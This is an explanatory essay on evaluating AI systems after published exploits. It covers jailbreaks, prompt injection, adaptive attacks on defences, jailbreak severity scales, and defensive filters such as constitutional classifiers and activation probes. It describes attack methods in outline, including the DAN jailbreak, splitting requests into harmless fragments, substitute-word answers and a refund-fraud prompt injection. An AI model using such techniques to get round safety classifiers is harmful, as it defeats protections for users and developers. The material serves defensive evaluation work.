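# Judging whether a repaired AI system can be trusted after its weaknesses are made public

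## What it means to trust a repaired AI system

People look for ways to make AI systems fail, some for profit and some so that the developer will repair the weakness, and many publish what they find. The developer then changes the system and usually announces a fix. After that, the developer, a business customer or sometimes a government has to decide whether to rely on the system again. This question belongs to adversarial machine learning, the part of computer security that studies how learned systems behave when an opponent chooses their inputs. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples or practice games, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, the strongest board-game programs and much of the software in self-driving cars are learned systems.

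### The terms

An *exploit* is an input, or a course of play, that reliably makes a system fail in a way its attacker wants. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo, which was playing without its look-ahead search, by luring it into passing too early. The usual exploit against chatbots is a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a language model (the system that produces a chatbot's text) so that it does what its safeguards should prevent.

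An exploit usually belongs to an *exploit family*, a group of exploits that rest on the same underlying weakness but differ in detail. In Go, one kind of trap may work with groups of stones of many sizes and in many places on the board. The Indian Express describes a chatbot example, in which researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by changing the style of their requests. One of the researchers said the style they picked was only one of many that would work.

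A *repair* is any change meant to stop a known exploit. The developer of a Go-playing program might add a rule about when the program may pass, or train it on positions where the exploit works. A chatbot's developer might filter requests before they reach the model, or train the model to refuse the kind of request that got through.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, for a stated attacker, budget and standard of success. An opponent that wins 97 games out of 100 has a rate of 97%, and if 3 prompts out of 300 draw a forbidden answer from a chatbot, the rate is 1%. The conditions matter as much as the percentage. At a rate of 1%, somebody who can send a thousand such prompts for free should expect about ten successes.

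Finally, an *adaptive attack* is one that somebody designs or retrains against the repaired system, knowing about the repair. In Go, the attacker's program plays practice games against the new version until it starts winning again. With a chatbot, a person works out what the new filter blocks and rewords the request to avoid it. The result of a test can depend on whether it uses old attacks or adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences for language models, mostly with success rates above 90%. The original evaluations of most of those defences had reported success rates near zero.

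### What "fixed" can mean

A developer who announces a fix might be making any of these claims:

1. The published exploit no longer works.
2. Its variants (the rest of the exploit family) no longer work.
3. Finding any new exploit costs more than the likely attacker will spend.

A hypothetical furniture shop runs a chatbot that can pay refunds. A customer posts a message online that tricks the chatbot into refunding $400 for a sofa nobody returned. The message falsely claims that the sender works for the shop. The shop installs a filter and runs a *replay test*, which means sending the published message again, unchanged. It sends the message 50 times, and the chatbot pays nothing. The shop then announces a fix, but the test supports that claim only for the published message.

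Then a tester writes 100 versions of the staff story, in other languages and with other job titles, and 30 of them get money. The shop improves the filter until all 100 fail. A second tester ignores the staff story, spends two days and $600 in wages, and finds that the chatbot loses track of what a customer has paid when an order changes several times. That mistake is also worth $400 a time, so two refunds more than cover the cost of finding it. The chatbot is still profitable to attack, even though the published message and every variant that anyone has tried now fail.

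If every new exploit is too hard to find, then so are new variants of the old one. The reverse doesn't hold. Passing a replay test gives no information about the variants, and a filter that stops the variants may have no effect on a weakness elsewhere in the system. The claims also need different amounts of evidence. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a published message still works, but can only try a sample of the variants because there is no end to them. The evidence that new exploits are hard to find is always that capable people tried hard and failed, and someone more capable may succeed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender needs to show that no attack works.

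A developer can correctly make more than one of these claims about the same system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks one published technique in over 99% of cases, and that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model.

Nobody expects a system without any weakness, so the safety of a repaired system has to be judged by how much effort it takes to attack. Researchers already define robustness this way. One definition in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) counts a Go program as robust if training an opponent to beat it takes a large amount of computing. The danger is in setting the required effort too low. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes two defences, one that an attack breaks in one second and another that it breaks in ten, and denies that the slower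 one is any more robust. Ten seconds of work would not deter anyone, so a repaired system has to withstand more effort than its actual attackers would put in. A tester who gives up sooner than they would has not tested whether it does.

### Why a learned system is harder to repair than a program

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared SQL injection with *prompt injection*. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application.

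Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command (a "parameterised query"), so that the database cannot treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives, for example, a recruiter's instruction and an applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that current countermeasures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks it quite possible that no countermeasure will ever completely stop prompt injection.

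The same difficulty affects refusals. The Indian Express explains that companies train refusals by showing the system thousands of requests it should not answer, from which it learns, only partly, to recognise others. What it learns is stored across a very large set of numerical weights, so when a jailbreak succeeds, there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. The engineer can train the model on more examples, which changes many weights at once with effects that are hard to predict, or put a filter around the model, which leaves the weakness in place.

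It is also impossible to list every input and check it. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, according to Wang and colleagues, and a request in ordinary language can be reworded without limit, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. Conventional programs also accept too many inputs to list, but a programmer can read the code and reason about all the inputs together, as with the parameterised query. No comparable argument is available for the large networks behind chatbots, so the developer has to rely on testing.

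This contrast can be overstated, because many software fixes fail too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in PyYAML, Pillow and Django, three widely used Python packages; the one in PyYAML later let attackers run their own code. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports on attacking and defending agents that took turns exploiting and fixing software flaws. The defender submitted a code change in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them, though the rounds were parts of continuing sessions and so were far from independent. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker then read the change and broke in again. A fix written to block one exploit can leave the underlying flaw open. Still, many software flaws have a complete fix that somebody can eventually write. According to David C, SQL injection is now rare on websites,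 though that took a decade of break-ins. Nobody knows whether prompt injection has a complete fix.

### Average performance and the worst case

A developer might reply that the system gets nearly everything right, and offer test results to prove it. Such results usually measure *average-case* performance, meaning how the system does on inputs as they ordinarily arrive. An attacker cares about the *worst case*, the inputs on which it does most badly. Write $f$ for the system, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right response and $L$ for a number that grows as the response gets worse. The average-case loss is

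$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,L(f(x),y)\,]$$

and the worst-case loss, in a slightly generalised version of the formula that Carlini and colleagues give, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker could put in place of $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over ordinary inputs. The only change is the maximum, but it makes the quantity much harder to measure. To estimate the average, a tester draws a few hundred inputs and takes the mean. To find the maximum, the tester has to search, and a search that comes up empty may just have been a poor one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) accordingly treats the usual tests as stand-ins for the true worst-case risk, and reports that better-designed attacks sharply lowered the measured accuracy of defences whose apparent strength was suspect.

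Random testing is close to useless for the rarest failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have a chance of just under 0.1% of hitting a failure even once:

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{6}} \approx 0.001$$

Such a system might run for years without trouble in ordinary use. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and one input that makes the system fail is enough if the attacker can use it repeatedly. This is how KataGo could play better than any human and still lose to an opponent that amateurs beat.

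### What publication changes

Once an exploit is public, more people use it. The shop's second tester paid $600 to find the accounting mistake, but if the tester posts it, everyone else gets it free. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a measurement of this effect in software security. Bilge and Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterward their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times.

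That figure is a maximum, and it comes from flaws that attackers had already found useful. Most disclosures attract much less interest. Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for only 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued flaws, about 4%. Project Glasswing provides more direct counter-evidence. In this programme, begun in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, finds that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before, and the number exploited did not change. Mosk infers that the firms were finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered,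 though he could not observe whether users installed the fixes. A published jailbreak probably resembles the cases of Bilge and Dumitraş more than those of Glasswing, since it is often a working exploit that anybody can copy.

Once a weakness is published, attackers also know roughly where it is and can vary what worked before. After one round of retraining, KataGo never lost to the old attacking program. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that program further, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, and it won 92% of its games.

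Attackers can learn from a repair. In conventional software, they can compare the old code with the new to find the bug. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the published fix "a roadmap to the bug". This used to take experts weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, the same researchers gave the AI model Mythos Preview the fixes for 21 Windows flaws, and it located 18 of the flaws in under six hours for about $2,200. It then built eight complete attacks at roughly $2,000 each. These are Anthropic's tests of its own model, and a real attacker would still have to reach a vulnerable machine and avoid detection.

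How much of this applies to AI systems depends on whether a company runs the model on its own servers or lets people download it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, so attackers cannot look for customers who have not updated. Attackers also cannot read the new filter's code, but they can send it messages and see which ones it blocks. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the defence completely, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. If people have already downloaded the model, the company cannot recall the unrepaired copies.

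The Indian Express reports that people who discover a jailbreak sometimes keep it secret so that they can use it before companies fix it. A developer who repairs every published weakness has therefore dealt with only some of the weaknesses attackers know about.

### Trust for a use, against an attacker

Suppose the furniture shop stops letting its chatbot handle refunds and has it answer only questions about delivery times. The model is as easy to fool as before, but nobody has a reason to spend $600 to fool it. The shop could reasonably trust it with this work but not with money. Similarly, a Go program known to fall for a certain trap is fine for practice but a bad choice for a match with a prize.

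Nobody can judge whether a repaired AI system can be trusted until somebody specifies what it will do and who might attack it. Security researchers call the second part a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Some uses will be too risky to trust however good the repair is. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains from prompt injection, it may not be a good use for a language model.

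An evaluator first works out what the published exploit exposed, then examines the developer's repair and how much it hinders legitimate users. Attackers who know of the repair try to break it, and the evaluator uses their results to estimate how much weakness remains. The evaluator then checks that estimate against the record of earlier repairs. Finally, the people responsible decide whether to return the system to use, with what limits, and what to watch for afterward.

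## Working out what the published weakness covers

A published exploit usually shows one failure of one version of a system. The evaluator confirms that failure and finds out what else fails for the same reason, because the developer will design the repair to fix whatever the report describes.

### Reproducing the report

The evaluator starts by running the exploit on the exact version that the reporter attacked. For a chatbot, that version includes the model, the company's standing instructions to it, the tools it can use and any *safety classifier*, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The evaluator also has to use the same settings as the original attack. For example, Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo both with and without its look-ahead search, and KataGo plays much better with the search on.

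A tester may not even know which model is answering. SecurityWeek reports that when someone asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for help in a sensitive area of cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but a tester who sends thousands of requests from a script and doesn't save the notices could easily grade Opus by mistake.

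A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. If an exploit works with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that $n$ tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$. An exploit that works 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so a developer who tries it ten times and sees nothing has learned very little. For the same exploit, sixty failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

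The developer can't do any of this without the exploit. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, says Anthropic at first described the evidence against Fable 5 as "verbal" in the dispute that led it to withdraw the model temporarily in June 2026. Sometimes a developer receives a report but doesn't follow it up. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the developer SpaceXAI a jailbreak, with screenshots of very dangerous answers, and got only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

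The evaluator also has to write down what counts as a success. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic answered that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are likely because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. A prompt that gets one of these requests answered has bypassed a safeguard, but the answer may be useless to a criminal. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak draws out one specific harmful behaviour, and a *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of them. Evaluators who count every bypass will get different attack success rates from those who count only harmful answers, even when they use the same transcripts.

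Somebody or something then has to apply the standard. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful requests. The testers had three judge models review every apparent success and accepted the majority verdict. This catches an error made by only one judge but not one shared by all three.

### Finding the edges of the family

Once the evaluator has reproduced the exploit, the next step is to vary it, preferably one feature at a time. The evaluator might change the wording, ask for something else, pick a harder target, stretch the exploit over a longer conversation or try it on another company's model. Failed variants are also worth recording because they show where the weakness stops. CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process for reproducing each reported attack and its variants and testing them on models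 from across the industry.

The length of the conversation is easy to overlook. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges. Within days it had extended the jailbreak to long tasks in which the model works through many steps on its own. A report written after the first few hours would have omitted these long tasks, which are the more worrying part of the weakness.

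The furniture shop from earlier shows how the description of a weakness affects its repair. Suppose the customer reports that a certain message gets a refund. An engineer who knows only that will block the message. If an evaluator finds that the trick works in any language and with any job title, the report becomes "the chatbot pays people who claim to work for the shop", and the engineer will look for claims of that kind. A few more tries might show that the chatbot also pays somebody who claims to be the courier. That would mean the chatbot believes whatever people tell it about themselves, and the engineer would probably make it check such claims against the shop's records. All three descriptions are accurate, but a repair based on either of the first two would not stop the courier claim.

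Some reporting channels make narrow descriptions almost inevitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the ones built into Google's products, which let a user mark a particular answer as unsafe but not describe the technique that produced it. An engineer who receives such a report has to guess the technique. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks would take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a report that includes a handful of well-chosen variants is far more useful than a report of one answer.

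Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that method. As Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the classifier targets the reported prompt, and the underlying model can still find the same vulnerabilities. The block rate of over 99% therefore applies only to the method Amazon reported.

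An evaluator can also define the family too broadly. The new classifier already blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one, and one aimed at everything resembling the exploit would presumably block even more.

### Grading severity

How urgent a repair is depends largely on what attackers could do without the exploit. Anthropic checked this by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

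This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have gotten more out of Fable 5 on harder targets. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but its post describes no test on such targets.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had discussed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. An evaluator scores the jailbreak on four axes:

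| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | No further than they could already go | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many different targets and tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
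| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A published exploit automatically gets the maximum score for discoverability, so the evaluator only has to score the other three axes.

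If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise, evaluators may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might, for example, raise it because the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no repair will be ready soon, or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with another open weakness. This rule prevents a developer from lowering an inconvenient result, but a developer that grades its own model still chooses the four scores used to calculate it.

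Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw in widely used logging software. In its examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find this flaw. Two examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could have found it, which makes the jailbreak severe. The last is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The rating changes even though the model does essentially the same thing each time. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and anyone who relies on an old one should check what public tools can do now.

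The moving baseline is sensible for deciding where to spend effort. Blocking something that any free scanner provides will annoy legitimate users and barely slow down a criminal. But if a competitor released a model with the same abilities as Fable 5 and weak safeguards, the ratings of Fable 5 jailbreaks would drop towards CJS-0, even though attackers would have more help than before. If every developer reasoned this way, each could conclude that its own jailbreaks were another developer's responsibility.

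The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released a similar draft. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the draft aims to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past AI models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores nearly the same four things from zero to three, and that the capability gain score sets a minimum and maximum for the others. A jailbreak that scores zero still needs attention under a company's ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then, so neither scale is a settled standard yet.

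0DIN, which collects reports of AI weaknesses, measures something else. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25\,B_V + 0.15\,B_M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F)$$

where $B_V$ is the share of AI companies affected, $B_M$ the share of models, $R$ the share of subjects on which the technique works and $F$ the average fidelity of the answers. A technique that works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. If it worked on one subject only, $R$ would be zero and the score 4.95. No term in the formula depends on whether the answers help an attacker, so the same jailbreak could score 6.95 here and CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. For planning a repair, 0DIN's number may be the more useful, since it comes closer to measuring the size of the exploit family.

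Critics have mostly objected to who does the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity, for example to chemical and biological weapons. But they note that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testers, which gives them a reason to understate what a jailbreak can do. They would have an independent clearinghouse do the grading. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to Anthropic's first outline of the scale, raises the same concern about ownership.

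CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or where the flawed software runs. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. Anthropic's CJS scale has a similar gap. A jailbreak matters much more in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions, but it gets the same level in both. The scale also wouldn't capture the furniture shop's problem. A message that tricks a chatbot into paying refunds costs the shop $400 each time, but its capability gain is zero because it gives nobody a new way to break into computers. A business that wants to know how serious a weakness is for its own use has to work out the damage itself.

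### How long published exploits stay in circulation

The history of jailbreaks gives developers little reason to expect that attackers will lose interest in a published exploit. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, dates from the launch of ChatGPT and was universal, meaning people could add the same text to almost any request. CNAS takes its illustration of DAN from a 2024 study by Xinyue Shen and colleagues of jailbreaks in circulation. In late 2026 Kumari was still using DAN as an example for newspaper readers, which shows that people remember it, though not that it works.

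Whether old techniques still work depends heavily on the model. In the tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, attacks that disguised a request in some fixed way almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that its testers spent $58 developing an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area they tried. Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories with about fifteen minutes of searching. The same testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

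Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, built from simple public techniques, in two of four leading models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this is probably the same evidence and shouldn't count twice. The results also describe models at single points in time, so they can't show how many months a particular prompt keeps working. They do suggest that a published technique can still be useful as part of a new jailbreak after developers have blocked the original prompt, and that it may keep working against models whose developers paid less attention.

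### Leaving the system running, restricting it or withdrawing it

Someone has to decide what to do with the system while the evaluator works out what the public exploit covers. The system can stay in service if attackers gain little from the exploit or the owner can easily reverse the damage. Anthropic proposes to respond faster to more severe jailbreaks. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

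Most cases call for some restriction. If the refund message starts spreading on a Saturday morning and three people an hour use it, the shop loses $1,200 an hour. The shop can have the chatbot pass every refund to staff, accept a backlog on Monday, and let the chatbot keep answering questions about deliveries. A developer of a general-purpose model can send suspicious requests to a weaker model or, as CNAS suggests, limit access to people whose identity it has verified. The developer has to set up those identity checks before an emergency. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so when the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, the company had to suspend the model for everyone.

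Complete withdrawal makes sense when the possible harm is severe and nobody can separate the dangerous function from the rest. But it also takes the system away from every legitimate user, perhaps over a weakness that turns out to be minor. An evaluator can reduce that risk by first trying the reported tasks on weaker public models, which is much quicker than mapping the whole family. If the weaker models cannot do the tasks, it is safer to assume the exploit is broad until tests show otherwise. Any restriction must then stay in place until a repair has passed its tests, because the exploit will still be public.

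## Blocking the exploit without retraining the model

The quickest repair is usually a *patch*, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters something around them, such as a filter, a rule or the list of actions the model is allowed to take. A developer can often install a patch the same day and remove it if it causes problems. The weakness stays in the model, so the patch protects only against the inputs it catches. Patches range from blocking a single message to removing a whole function.

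### Matching the text of the attack

The narrowest patch compares each incoming message with the text of the published exploit and blocks any match. It takes very little computation and hardly ever blocks an innocent customer, who is unlikely to write the furniture shop's refund message by chance. But changing one word defeats it. An engineer can loosen the match with a *regular expression*, a pattern that allows for variation, such as "staff" within ten words of "refund". This catches many rewordings, but it also blocks a customer who complains that the staff were rude and asks for a refund, and it misses the exploit if it is written in Portuguese.

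Similarity search compares messages by meaning instead of spelling. A program turns each message into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter blocks any message whose numbers are close to those of a known attack. If the embedding program handles several languages, the filter will probably block the Portuguese message because its numbers will be close to the original's. It probably won't block a message in some simple code, which looks like gibberish to the embedding program even if the chatbot can decode it.

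### What a few examples can teach a filter

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such patches work against attacks other than the ones they were built from. The experiment is dated, since its targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, but it compares several kinds of patch under the same conditions.

Peng and colleagues took six known jailbreak techniques and showed the defender a few successful examples of each, or only one in the hardest case. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per technique, each using the same trick to ask for something else, a step they call *proliferation*. The defender used the imitations, together with ordinary harmless requests, to update a defence. They tested the result on new attacks that used the same technique and on an unseen variant of it. For example, one technique was to write the request in a code,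 and its unseen variant used a different code.

They compared five ways of using the examples:

| Method | What the defender does with the examples | Effect of switching to unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes a pattern for each example, and any match blocks the message | Protection drops considerably |
| Embedding | A simple statistical model learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless messages | Protection drops considerably |
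| Few-shot guard | A safety classifier gets the five most similar known attacks to look at beside each new message | Smaller drop |
| Fine-tuned guard | The defender retrains the safety classifier on the examples | Smaller drop, and the best protection overall |
| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder to add to the user's message | Sometimes better than on the original technique |

The fine-tuned guard clearly performed best. After one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same techniques and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. Fine-tuning the guard retrains the classifier but leaves the chatbot's own weights alone, so it still counts as a patch. Regular expressions cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same techniques from a single example, and would have looked like a good repair if they had been tested only on those techniques.

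Most of the guard's advantage came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained it on only the observed examples, repeated to fill out the training set, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average. With the full set of imitations, the rate was about 1.3%. The same imitations only about halved the attack success rates for the regular expressions and the embedding method. Using a better model to write the imitations helped the guard somewhat and the other methods very little.

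A filter can also score well by blocking more of everything. To rule that out, Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained guard to refuse as many requests as before. On a separate collection of real users' messages, its refusals rose only slightly. They point out that the increase may be small partly because the retrained guard was trained on harmless messages from that same collection, while the original guard probably was not.

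The bigger reservation is that the researchers chose the "unseen" variants in advance, and nobody attacked the updated guard itself. Peng and colleagues concede that people who know how the defence adapts may be able to design attacks around it, and the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke give reason to expect that they can. Somebody also has to notice a successful jailbreak before the method can learn anything. That may be acceptable if an attacker needs weeks of answers to do damage, but the patch comes too late if one answer is enough.

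Developers have since adopted much of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a team that reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests again. One example is the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost exactly the same as without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak did not make the model less capable. With the original safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none. The 0% result applies only to "this attack", and the UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing up to launch.

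### Classifiers on requests and answers

A safety classifier scores each request or answer, and the system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier has learned what harmful content is like, and not just what past attacks looked like, it can stop an attack unlike any on record. Checking answers is especially useful because an attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer eventually has to contain the dangerous information in usable form.

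The best-documented example is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. Language models used the list to write large numbers of example requests and answers, then translated them, rephrased them and rewrote them in the form of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every *token* (a word or piece of a word) and can stop the model mid-sentence. If a new danger appears, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

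To test a prototype, Anthropic hired a *red team*, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The 183 active participants together spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on it and could earn up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, even when an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's counted as a success. Nine of their reports described jailbreaks that got more than six questions answered at that standard.

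Simon Willison was disappointed, he wrote on his weblog, that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a jailbreak that answers some of the questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that an amateur needs help with every step of a long process. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each of ten independent steps, the attacker gets all ten about 0.6% of the time. Their argument is reasonable for the amateur, but Willison's objection still applies to a trained chemist who is stuck on one step.

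The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the researchers built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. The new version needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. But the people who had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked the second version, so the 4.4% figure measures only its resistance to generated jailbreaks.

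In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to it. The private test had involved total effort of the same order but had produced no universal jailbreak.

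Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them and spotted people who kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but the challenge lasted only a week, and a real attacker could take longer.

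Some failures in these tests were unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype worked because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An evaluator therefore has to attack the installed system, since even an accurate classifier can be integrated incorrectly.

The attacks that beat the 2025 design mostly exploited the separation between its two halves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text, or had the model answer in substitute words that mean nothing to a reader who hasn't seen the question. These disguises also reduce the model's accuracy. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another.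 The large difference between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The fix was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the model's answer together with the request that led to it. A strange phrase about food flavouring is much easier to judge next to the question. But a fairly large classifier has to process every exchange, which increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half.

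### Reading the model's internal activations

A cheaper filter looks inside the model. While a language model processes a token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, its *activations*. These already carry a good deal of information about what the text means, so a classifier can use them without reading the text again. The simplest version, a *linear probe*, takes a weighted sum:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

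Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a harmless answer.

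The probe performs nearly as well on recorded attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and such a classifier make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two ordinary classifiers. In Anthropic's final design, the probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

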